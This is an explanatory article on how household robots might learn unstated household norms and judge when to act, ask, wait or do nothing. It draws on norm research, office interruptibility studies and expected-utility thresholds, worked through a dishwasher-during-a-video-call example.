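# How household robots can learn unstated situational norms without constant instruction

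## What are unstated household norms, and why can they not simply be programmed in?

Household robots do chores such as vacuuming, folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. To do them well, a robot must also follow the many rules that people keep at home but nobody states. For example, people don't run the blender while a baby sleeps or open letters addressed to someone else. Researchers in robotics, psychology and artificial intelligence study how a robot could learn such rules from the home, because a robot that needs instructions every time saves its owners little trouble. These rules are called situational norms. A situational norm is an expectation, shared by the people concerned, that an action is required, allowed or forbidden in a given context. The context is whatever decides which norm applies, including who is present, where and when they are there, and what they are doing.

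Suppose a robot has loaded the dishwasher at 9.40 p.m. while a resident is on a video call in the next room, and nobody has said anything about noise. Starting the dishwasher would complete the robot's task but might disturb the call. A person who lived there would probably know what to do from many details, such as how loud the dishwasher is, how thin the wall is, whether the call is with a grandmother or an employer, and whether anybody needs the pans by morning.

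### Norms, preferences, house rules and safety limits

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it (prevalence) and demand that others in the community follow it (normative demand).

A norm differs from a widespread habit in that people demand it of one another. Plenty of people take milk in their coffee without expecting other customers to do the same, but everybody in a coffee shop expects everybody else to queue. A norm doesn't require punishment. If a family has kept quiet during calls for years without anyone saying a sharp word, that is still a norm as long as they expect it of one another.

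A year later Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, wrote the idea as a tuple of five items:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the kind of norm and its force, which can be expressed as a single number from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription (something one is supposed to do). P is how far the community actually complies. In the dishwasher scene, S is the household, C is an evening with someone on a call nearby, and A is starting a loud machine. D_f might be around −0.5, for something people frown on but don't forbid.

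Preferences, house rules and safety limits also guide behaviour at home, and a robot that confuses them with norms will make different mistakes with each. A preference is what one person wants, whether or not others share or expect it. For example, one resident may like the mugs on the left-hand shelf when nobody else cares. A house rule is an instruction that somebody has stated, such as "shoes off at the door". It may also be a norm, but a notice on the fridge that everyone ignores is not one, because it fails the prevalence condition. A safety limit holds in every situation, whatever the residents expect. For example, the robot must never shut the dishwasher door on a child's hand. Engineers can and should program safety limits in beforehand.

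The definition fits a household less well than it fits a coffee shop. In a home of two, "enough people" means both of them, or perhaps one who minds and one who goes along with it, so a norm can be hard to distinguish from one person's preference that the other respects. Someone living alone has mostly preferences, plus whatever the neighbours expect about noise at night.

### Why a complete list fails

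The obvious engineering solution is to write the norms down. Malle and colleagues' 2020 paper provides a format for this, a cube whose three axes are contexts, actions and kinds of norm. Each filled cell is one norm.

Programming in a norm for every situation would require a very large table. A home with eight rooms, four periods of the day, six kinds of activity and four residents who may each be in or out (sixteen combinations) has 8 × 4 × 6 × 16 = 3,072 contexts. With a hundred possible actions, that makes 307,200 pairs of context and action. Most cells would stay empty, because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts, and a computer could easily store the rest. But somebody would have to know which cells to fill, and these crude features would still leave out details that matter, such as whether the door is closed or whether a resident on a call is wearing headphones.

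Norms also carry over poorly from one context to another. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a board room and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. This partly reflects the choice of pictures, which included settings as different as a cave and a board room. A kitchen at breakfast surely shares more norms with the same kitchen at dinner, but that hardly helps a household robot, because its contexts look alike to a camera and the right action may depend on whether the voice behind the door comes from a meeting or a television.

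People also listed about one and a half fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. In a second experiment, 100 people pressed a key to say whether an action was prescribed or prohibited in a scene. They were slower on prohibitions and less accurate at telling the scene's own prohibitions from ones taken from elsewhere. "Don't run the dishwasher during a call" is a prohibition, so a list made by asking residents would probably have the fewest entries for the kind of norm this robot needs. A resident could state the norm as a prescription, "keep quiet during calls", but then the robot would have to work out that running the dishwasher breaks it.

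Exceptions make the list even longer. The 2020 paper gives the example of a nursing robot with the norm "be quiet" in a patient's room. The robot later needs to learn to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication. Each exception can be added as a new context, which is roughly what the paper proposes. But the exceptions depend on why people want quiet. A household might have the norm "no dishwasher during calls." If the reason is that noise disrupts the call, the norm stops applying when the resident takes the phone into the garden, but it still applies if the reason is a child sleeping upstairs. The wording of the norm doesn't distinguish these cases, so the robot has to learn separately when the norm applies.

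Expectations also vary from home to home. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025), a model for controlling robots, makes a similar point about physical skill: "every home is different, with different objects in different places". Some families talk over the dishwasher every night, and a robot shipped with a strict rule about noise would leave them with dirty plates for no reason. Homes also change after the robot arrives. If a resident starts working from home, noise in the kitchen may no longer be acceptable all day.

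The last difficulty is that people rarely mention norms that everyone already follows. Malle and colleagues point out that spoken and written instructions about norms are rare, and that compliance attracts no comment because "Nobody gets praised for standing in line". If everyone obeys a prohibition, there may also be no behaviour to observe. If no resident has ever started the dishwasher during a call, nobody has had cause to complain, and nobody will think of it when the installer asks for the house rules. Even when people do state a norm, the 2019 paper argues, they always leave the context and the action underspecified. For example, a rule against starting the dishwasher during a call leaves open whether a webinar with the microphone muted counts as a call.

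Advance programming is still useful. Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which designers give the robot a starting set of norms and the robot revises it through instruction, observation, people's approval or disapproval, and requests for advice. They also suggest restricting where a robot works, since a cafeteria robot encounters fewer kinds of context than a general helper. A home robot can have the starting set, but its work is harder to restrict because people would buy it for general help around the house.

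### Scoring outcomes and weighing hypotheses

Designers can also replace the list with a reward function, which is a rule that scores states or actions. A learning system then searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step.

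Suppose a robot earns 10 points for clean dishes and loses 1 for every hour of delay. Starting at 9.40 scores 10 and waiting half an hour scores 9.5, so the robot starts at once. If noise during a call subtracts 4 points, starting at once scores only 6, so the robot waits. But someone still had to think of the penalty, choose its size and define a call, which involves much of the same work as writing the list.

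Malle and colleagues also object that the single score mixes norms with preferences. A resident's dislike of lemon-scented detergent and the household's expectation of quiet would both appear only as lost points, although people will hold each other, and the robot, only to the expectation of quiet. They suggest instead treating efficiency as a mild norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3, and having the robot look for the plan that violates norms the least. With quiet at −0.5, waiting is the smaller violation because it breaks only the efficiency norm. They would give no points for mere compliance, because a robot complies with countless prohibitions at any moment and could collect reward for each one, such as not crashing into a wall. They had not yet fully tested the scheme when they published it.

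Either way, the robot needs to know which norm this household has, and usually it won't know for certain. It can instead assign a probability to each of several hypotheses. Suppose three are equally likely at the start: residents want quiet during calls, residents want quiet late in the evening, or nobody minds noise. One afternoon a resident switches off the washing machine just before joining a call. Suppose the chance of this event is 0.6 if the hypothesis about calls is true and 0.1 under each of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance and rescales the results to add up to 1. The hypothesis about calls rises from one third to 0.75, and the other two fall to 0.125 each. These numbers are invented, and getting sensible ones is a large part of the problem in practice, but the method lets a robot learn from events that nobody intended as instruction.

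### What a household robot of 2026 consists of

A robot gets its evidence about a home through its sensors. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, lists the inputs to the part of the robot that controls movement: cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own posture. The list does not include sound, so a conversation in the next room would have to influence the robot's decisions in some other way.

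Household robots often have a planner above the layer that controls movement. The planner is commonly a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, such as the next step of a chore. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) expected general-purpose models of this kind to do more of the work of understanding what needs doing, deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a long task. Learned motor skills then turn each step into motion. Figure's *Helix* describes a design in which a slow system handles goals while a fast one adjusts the body 200 times a second. The last part is memory, which lets the robot retain corrections from one day to the next and may be as simple as a map and some written notes.

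Whether to start the dishwasher now depends on the planner and the memory, because the motor skill that presses the button works equally well at any hour. Some recent systems also rely less on language in their base model. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure's newer Helix 2.5 started from random values and learned first from a large collection of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model. In a system built like Helix 2.5, any knowledge of manners drawn from written text would have to come from a separate planner.

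### Robots in real homes by late 2026

Some homes now have paid robot cleaners, but in the best-documented service a person still operates them. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering humanoid cleaners to selected applicants in July at $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with the AI assisting. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that in December the service was still open only to selected applicants and usually sent two robots per visit. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covered a service at €26 an hour whose provider reported growing demand and a waiting list. The best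 evidence of robots working without a human operator comes from a trial by Figure. In September its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without any new training. The robots tidied toys, made beds and folded towels, chores they had learned elsewhere, and completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 腾讯科技 reported that any safety intervention by a human counted as a failure.

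That trial judged success by physical results, such as whether every toy was in the basket, the towel was folded, and the pillows and blanket were in place. It did not score whether it was a good moment to make the bed. In a service like Tau's, a human operator can supply some of that judgement, at least for whatever the cameras and microphones pick up, but a 56% success rate at chores does not measure that part of the operator's job.

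## What is known about when people can be interrupted?

Whether now is a good moment for a robot to make the bed depends mostly on the people nearby. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to measure people's interruptibility, which is how acceptable they find being interrupted at a given moment. Most of the early studies took place in offices, where the interruptions came from telephones, email and chat programs.

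### Ratings and sensors in offices

Researchers can't observe interruptibility directly, so they have to ask people about it. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues recorded four university administrators in their offices for 14 to 22 working days each, 602 hours in all. About twice an hour, a computer asked them aloud to rate their interruptibility from 1 (most interruptible) to 5 (least). The administrators were present for 672 prompts and ignored 54 of them, nearly always because they were on the phone or had a visitor. The researchers counted the ignored prompts as 5s. Including these, 32% of the ratings were 5s.

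The team wanted to know which sensors were worth building before they built any. Students watched the five minutes of recording before each prompt and noted, for every 15 seconds, details a sensor could plausibly detect, such as whether anyone was talking, whether the occupant was on the phone and how many guests were in the room. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because a hidden person does the machine's work. Statistical models built from the notes distinguished a 5 from any lower rating with about 78% accuracy. Always predicting a lower rating would have been right 68% of the time.

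Two years later, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues compared the models' 78% accuracy with people's in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, a longer article with the same main title. They showed 40 observers short clips from the same offices and asked them to imagine walking in and deciding whether to interrupt. The observers could tell a 5 from a lower rating 76.9% of the time, while never answering 5 would have scored 70.6% on their clips. On the full five-point scale, they were right 30.7% of the time, hardly better than always answering 5. Confident observers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and 30-second clips were no more useful than 15-second clips.

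The observers also tended to overestimate how interruptible the occupant was. They judged the occupant more interruptible than the occupant had reported in half of all cases, and less interruptible in only 19%. Fogarty and colleagues suspected self-interest, since people who want to interrupt have a reason to think the other person is free. A robot trained on observers' judgements would probably learn the same bias.

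The best model reached 82.4%, and a single simulated sensor that detected whether anybody was talking reached 75.9%. The comparison slightly favors the models, because they had learned from other ratings by the same four administrators, whereas the observers did not know the administrators. But it showed that crude cues provide much of the information available to an onlooker.

Real sensors worked about as well as the simulated ones. In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Hudson and Lai fitted the offices of ten workers at a corporate research laboratory with microphones, motion detectors and switches on doors and phones, and also logged their computer use. They used 975 ratings from the workers to build a model that was 79.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for never predicting a 5, the rating for the worst moments to interrupt.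 But the model missed 157 of the 292 ratings of 5, so a system that spoke up whenever the model predicted a lower rating would have interrupted at more than half of the worst moments. Designers can make a model more cautious. Hudson and colleagues tuned one that avoided unwanted interruptions in 90% of its predictions, and its overall accuracy fell only to 75%.

One of the ten workers asked the team to remove the sensors early because the prompts annoyed her. Asking people whether they can be interrupted interrupts them, and a household robot that learned by asking would have the same problem.

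### Putting a price on an interruption

A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't say how much an interruption costs. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid one. Their system estimates the probability that a person is in a state of low, medium or high cost, given evidence E from the computer, calendar, camera and microphone. The expected cost of an interruption D is then

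ECI(D) = Σᵢ p(Iᵢ | E) · u(D, Iᵢ)

where Iᵢ is one of the three states and u(D, Iᵢ) is what the person would pay to avoid D in that state. Suppose a phone call costs someone $0.50 in the low state, $2 in the medium state and $10 in the high one, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected cost is $0.30 + $0.60 + $1.00 = $1.90. More than half of it comes from the state that is least likely, so a robot could be fairly sure that someone is free and still have reason to hold back. Whether it should depends on what the interruption would achieve.

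Three office workers each supplied five hours of recorded work, then watched the videos and labelled when the cost of interrupting them was low, medium or high. A personal model picked the right state 73% of the time for the first worker, against 53% for always choosing the most common state. For the second, the figures were 64% and 37%. The models would probably be less accurate on a new day. The researchers cut the first worker's recordings into 9,384 two-second pieces and tested the model on a random 15% of them, so most test pieces came from just before or after a piece the model had learned from.

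The models also worked poorly on people they weren't trained on. When Horvitz and Apacible applied the first worker's model to the second, accuracy dropped to 28%, and in the other direction, to 32%. Both are worse than always guessing the most common state. A model trained on all three workers did better, at 55% and 66%. This suggests that a robot could arrive with a general model and adjust it to each resident, although three people is a small sample. In *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, the adjustment came from a training phase in which the system occasionally asked users how interruptible they were.

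### Pauses between steps

Good and bad moments to interrupt office work can also be seconds apart. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, tested this with 12 people who planned a route, edited a document and sorted emails on a computer. In earlier experiments, the researchers had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the boundaries between steps where effort was lowest and highest. In the email task, the best moment to interrupt was just after someone dropped a message into a folder, and the worst was after they selected a message but before they dragged it.

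People were interrupted with a short news article and had to choose a title for it. They resumed their work in 2.06 seconds on average after an interruption at the best moment, compared with 6.69 seconds after the worst moment and 5.66 after a random one. They also rated the system as more respectful when it interrupted at the best moment than at the worst. Annoyance ratings were lower at the best moments, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

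The best moment to interrupt was usually only a few seconds away from worse ones, so a system could often gain most of the benefit by waiting briefly, and it doesn't need to understand the task. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that looked for signs of a breakpoint, the boundary between two units of activity, and released notifications when it detected one. Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments had shown that larger breakpoints, such as switching from programming to a music player, reduced disruption more than small ones. The models in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) detected breakpoints reasonably well but did worse than expected at telling large ones from small ones.

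### A robot that walks in and asks

Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi studied robots that worked among hospital staff. According to *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018), those robots interrupted people at arbitrary moments, whenever the robots needed attention. Banerjee's team cites the study as evidence that interruptions can make people dislike the interrupter. The team then built a mobile robot that could use its own sensors to judge when to interrupt, and compared it with one that behaved like the hospital robots.

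The experiment had 42 participants, aged 21 to 29, who built structures out of wooden pieces in a mock factory. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structure. It waited at the table for up to two minutes, and participants could ignore it. To give the robot idle people to judge as well as busy ones, the experimenters twice faked a technical fault and sent the participant to a couch for about six minutes, with books, a silent television and their own phone.

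The robot interrupted a third of the participants after a random wait. For another third, a hidden person watched the robot's camera feed and signalled when to interrupt. For the rest, the robot used a model whose inputs were where the participant was looking, the angles of their arms and shoulders, and nearby objects such as a book, a cup or a phone. The model had no access to the participant's schedule. It was a latent-dynamic conditional random field, which labels a sequence of observations while tracking the hidden states behind them. The robot approached once the model had labelled the participant "interruptible" for 2.5 seconds without a break.

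An earlier version of the model had performed almost perfectly on recordings from a controlled kitchen. In pilot runs of the factory task its F1 score was only 0.79, and its label often flickered while the scene barely changed. (F1 combines the share of "interruptible" labels that are correct with the share of interruptible moments the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) The team added body pose and replaced hand-labelled objects with automatic detection, and the score rose to 0.87. The following results compare the three ways of choosing the moment:

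| | Random | Model | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching a busy participant | 16.8 s | 46.3 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle participant | 18.8 s | 9.9 s | 2.8 s |
| Share of interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median delay before a busy participant began to help | 48.2 s | 21.0 s | 12.4 s |
| Median requests ignored per participant | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
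| Median score for good timing and consideration, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Almost a third of the model's interruptions came in the middle of a build, despite its F1 of 0.87. This is probably partly because the robot checked twice a second and needed only five wrong labels in a row to start an interruption, so a long build gave it many chances to make that mistake.

Participants completed about as many tasks in total under all three conditions. When the hidden person timed the requests, participants received fewer of them, about eight per session instead of ten, but ignored hardly any.

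Banerjee and colleagues conclude that awareness of interruptibility makes the robot more efficient. Their data clearly support this when a hidden person timed the robot's interruptions. When the model timed them, the shorter delay was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and neither the number of ignored requests nor the total time spent at the table improved over random timing. The model's clearest benefit was social, since participants found its robot more considerate.

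Two people took turns across sessions as the hidden person, so the human benchmark depended on who was watching. Both had the same instructions and the same video, but one never interrupted a build, while the other liked to step in just as a participant was finishing and sometimes came too early.

### Why a screen interruption costs more

In studies of computer work, interruptions often hurt performance substantially. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey cite an experiment in which people interrupted by notifications during a task took up to 27% longer and made up to twice as many errors. The assembly workers may have been unaffected because their task was physical. According to earlier research that Banerjee and colleagues discuss, a half-built structure stays in view, whereas a document can be hidden by a window, so people can finish a convenient part and choose when to switch.

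Being free to delay a response may matter as much as visibility. Iqbal and Bailey covered people's work with a window and told them to deal with the window at once, whereas the builders could leave the robot waiting for two minutes. The experiments also differ in how much thinking the work needed, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

At home, someone chopping onions can finish the onion before answering a robot's question about where a bowl goes, but someone on a video call can't put off the noise of a dishwasher that starts. The noise immediately covers up the conversation, much as the window covered the document. Many household norms concern noise, smells, light or someone standing in the way, and the reassuring result from the assembly study doesn't extend to those. The study also measured only output, and people can get just as much done while still wanting the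 robot to leave.

### What carries over to a home

All of these experiments took place in workplaces or laboratories. The findings about pauses between steps probably transfer best to homes. In research that Iqbal and Bailey summarise, people watched videos of others folding clothes, washing dishes and making beds, and marked where one unit of action ended and the next began. Their marks generally agreed to within a second. A robot with a question about the laundry could therefore wait until someone puts down the folded towel, without knowing anything about that person's day.

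Quiet and stillness are riskier cues. The office models learned that talking and phone calls meant "don't interrupt", but a sleeping person does neither, nor does a parent trying to get a baby to sleep. No office worker in these studies was rated while asleep, so a model trained on the data could treat a dark, silent bedroom as a good place to ask a question. Talk is also ambiguous at home. Two people chatting over the washing-up may not mind a question, but they would if they were arguing, and a sensor that detects only speech can't tell the difference.

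A robot could also mistake a resting person for one who is free to be interrupted. Banerjee's team defined a good interruption as one that came while the participant was idle, which makes sense in a factory where the couch is for waiting. At home, a tired person may be sitting on the couch to rest. A robot that had learned the factory's definition would approach within seconds of somebody sitting down.

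When a robot interrupts someone who is giving care, the interruption may bother the person receiving care instead. A resident helping an elderly parent out of the bath might tolerate a question that embarrasses the parent. In the office studies, one occupant rated each room, so there was no need for a rule about whose rating counts when several people share a room. Babies also can't give ratings, and people with advanced dementia can't easily do so.

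Household robots would also have less evidence to use. Much of Horvitz and Apacible's accuracy came from data on what people were doing on their computers. With only the camera, microphone and calendar, accuracy fell from 73% to 57% for one worker and from 64% to 58% for the other. A robot without a microphone also couldn't detect whether anyone was talking, which was the best single cue in the administrators' offices.

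### People disagree about the right moment

People want different things, and even perfect sensors would not change that. The clearest measurement comes from a study of typed group chats, *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which 89 people in groups of two to four planned trips or discussed research. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as the price of a hotel. The members of each group separately marked the best point in the chat for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that the message should not appear at all.

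Everyone in the group picked the same best point for only 30% of the messages. When people discussed one another's choices and could revise their own, they kept the same best point 85% of the time. But for 77% of the messages, everyone found at least one point acceptable. This is encouraging for a robot that lives with several people, since it usually needs only a moment that nobody minds.

Choosing when to send a message is harder during a live conversation than with the full conversation available. The researchers tested 15 language models in 28 configurations. Given the whole conversation, the models chose somebody's best point 57.8% of the time. This fell to 19.0% when the conversation appeared one turn at a time and the model had to commit as it went along. In this live task, 46.4% of the messages came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and 1.0% came after every range had ended.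 People who had not been in the chats scored 23.7% on the live task, while the best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, scored 32.8%.

Wang and colleagues found that 92.8% of the models' written justifications for speaking were about whether the message was relevant, while 0.14% were about whether to wait. This is a plausible cause of bad timing, but the task itself probably contributes. A model can't reverse a decision to speak, so each turn is another chance to be early, as each half-second is for Banerjee's robot. The human volunteers were also early in 39.7% of cases. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised their score only to 22.4%.

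A typed message that comes too early is easy to ignore, but in a car, as in a home, a spoken message reaches people whatever they are doing. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in a virtual self-driving car, where they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone or watched a video. One version of the car's assistant announced every event immediately. The other followed a plan the researchers had fixed in advance. It spoke at once about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds to mention a later arrival time, and said nothing about a mild slowdown.

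On a scale from 1 to 7, passengers rated the selective assistant 2.14 for interruption and the one that always spoke 3.71. They also found the selective assistant's choices more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50) but less useful (3.71 against 4.51). The loss of usefulness came from the messages it left out. When it said nothing about a pedestrian crossing the road, its usefulness score dropped from 4.71 to 2.39, whereas delaying a message caused no significant drop. The experiment never compared delay and silence for the same event, so some of this gap may reflect which events the researchers chose to leave out.

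Average trust was almost identical for the two assistants, but passengers who already trusted self-driving cars judged the selective assistant's choices more favourably than those who didn't (a strong correlation, r = 0.79). Some passengers liked not having to hear about things they could see through the windshield, while others took the silence to mean that the car might not have noticed a pedestrian.

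The same could happen with a dishwasher. If a robot quietly waits for a call to end before starting it, one resident may find this considerate, while another may see the full machine sitting idle and assume the robot has forgotten it. Hamid and colleagues suggest a brief acknowledgement, with the details left for later. At home this could be a small light or a line on a phone, which would reassure the second resident without making noise during the call.

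## How should a robot choose between acting, asking, waiting and doing nothing?

A robot beside a full dishwasher during a video call can start the machine, ask somebody, wait, or leave it alone, and it has to choose without knowing for certain what the residents want. Designers of office software faced the same problem in the 1990s, when programs began offering help that people hadn't requested. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* covers software in which either the person or the machine may take the next step. It proposes choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

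### An email assistant with three options

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier trained first on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and then on the user's own behavior. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

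There are four possible outcomes when the only options are acting and not acting. Write A for acting, G for the user having the goal, and ¬ for "not". The utilities are then u(A,G), u(A,¬G), u(¬A,G) and u(¬A,¬G). If p is the probability that the user has the goal,

value of acting = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

value of not acting = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

The expected utilities of acting and not acting are straight lines when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants help, and they cross at a threshold p\*. If B is the gain from acting when the user wants help, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and L is the loss from acting when the user doesn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), then p\* = L / (B + L). The program should act whenever p is above p\*.

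The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on another task, which raises L and the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more if they don't get help, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

Asking adds a third line. It starts above the line for acting because a question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, and it ends below because people who want the action would rather the program did it without asking. This typically creates two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

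Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles concern timing and mistakes. LookOut gave people time to read a message before making its offer, and waited longer for longer messages. Users could dismiss the offer by closing the message or saying "not now" or "go away". If they ignored its question, its animated character apologised and disappeared. When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A household robot could similarly add the detergent, choose the programme and leave a resident to press start.

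These features reduce the loss from a wrong guess, so a program with them can reasonably help more often. Horvitz presented LookOut as a demonstration and reported no trial against simpler rules, so the thresholds are supported by logic but not by evidence that they left users better off.

### The thresholds for a dishwasher

For the dishwasher, let p be the probability that running it now is welcome, b the benefit if it is, h the harm if it isn't, and c the cost of asking. The cost of asking is what a question costs the person in time, attention and annoyance, on the same scale as the benefits of acting. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that residents' answers are reliable. Then

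value of acting = pb − (1 − p)h

value of asking = pb − c

A robot that asks loses c whatever the answer. It gains b if the answer is yes and leaves the machine off if the answer is no. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/b, and better than acting when p is below 1 − c/h. Both conditions can hold only if c is less than bh/(b + h). If c is greater than that, the robot should never ask, and should act when p is above h/(b + h). This threshold is Horvitz's p\*, with B = b and L = h.

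Suppose b is 10 and h is 30, so that spoiling a call is three times as bad as clean dishes are good. The table gives the value of each option when a question is a minor bother (c = 2) and when it interrupts a call (c = 9).

| Probability that it is welcome | Act | Ask, c = 2 | Ask, c = 9 | Best if c = 2 | Best if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26 | −1 | −8 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
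| 0.50 | −10 | 3 | −4 | Ask | Do nothing |
| 0.80 | 2 | 6 | −1 | Ask | Act |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Act | Act |

When the penalty for asking a question is 2, the robot does nothing if the probability p that its action is welcome is below 0.20, asks if p is between 0.20 and about 0.93, and acts if p is higher. A penalty of 9 is over the limit of 7.5, so asking is never best and the robot acts when p is above 0.75. Oddly, at p = 0.8 the robot then starts a noisy machine during a call because a question would be too disruptive, even though there is a one-in-five chance that this is unwelcome.

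### Waiting for the call to end

The odd result disappears once the robot can wait. Suppose that waiting for the call to end subtracts 1 for the delay, and that asking after the call subtracts 2. At p = 0.8, waiting and then asking is worth 8 − 1 − 2 = 5, compared with 2 for acting at once and −1 for asking during the call. The end of the call may also remove most of the doubt. If p rises to 0.95 when the resident hangs up, the robot should start the machine without asking, which is worth 8 − 1 = 7.

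Horvitz and his colleagues studied this kind of waiting under the name bounded deferral. The system holds a message until the person is free, but delivers it anyway after a set time. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long that time should be. In their main case, a busy person becomes free at a constant rate of λ per minute, however long they have been busy already. Let k be the extra cost of going ahead while the person is busy, and f(t) the cost of a delay of t minutes. The expected cost of waiting at most t minutes is

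W(t) = (k + f(t)) · e^(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds

The first term covers the case where the person is still busy when time runs out, and the second covers the case where they become free earlier. The slope of W is e^(−λt) · (f′(t) − λk), so waiting a little longer reduces the expected loss as long as f′(t), the loss per minute of delay, is less than λk.

In the dishwasher example, the robot's best option during the call is worth 2 and asking afterwards is worth 6 before any penalty for delay, so k is 4. If the call will last another 30 minutes on average, λk is 4/30, or about 0.13 per minute. A delay penalty of 1 per half-hour is only about 0.03 per minute, so the robot should wait. But if somebody needs the pans in the morning, the penalty rises sharply as the last chance to finish the programme approaches, and the robot may have to go ahead before then.

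Office data suggested that a short wait would often be enough to avoid interrupting someone busy. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) analysed 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees, who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within two minutes. For two employees, the paper also calculated the effect of holding email alerts for up to four minutes. The number delivered during busy periods in a working week would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to 0 for the other.

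A household robot can't rely on the four-minute figure, because a video call or a baby's nap lasts far longer than these busy periods. The same formula applies, but the robot needs a rough estimate of how long each activity usually lasts, and an hour's delay is worse than a minute's.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to improve the robot's choice. With a reliable answer, the dishwasher decision is worth pb. Without one, it is worth the larger of 0 and pb − (1 − p)h. The difference is the smaller of pb and (1 − p)h. With b = 10 and h = 30, this is 5 at p = 0.5, rises to a maximum of 7.5 at p = 0.75 and falls to 1.5 at p = 0.95. No question about the dishwasher can be worth more than 7.5, so asking is never worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to 9.

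An answer is most valuable at p = 0.75, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, not at p = 0.5, where the robot is most uncertain. A robot that asked whenever it was most uncertain would ask at the wrong times, and would also ask questions that can't affect what it does. For example, if it's going to wait for the call to end anyway, it doesn't need to know who is on the line. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that question people, measures questions by computing how much each missing fact can change the best decision.

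A robot can also get information without asking anyone. Horvitz suggested in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) that systems should consider when to pause for more sensing as well as for dialogue. A robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to listen for voices or check a calendar. These methods may be less reliable than asking, but they take none of the resident's attention.

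Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the idea to language models. Their system asks the model for the probability of each thing the user might want. It then considers several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question q it simulates the possible answers y, estimates the probabilities again after each one, and calculates

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · (value of the best action after answer y) − (value of the best action now)

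The system asks the question for which VoI(q) − c is highest. When no question has a positive result, it stops and acts.

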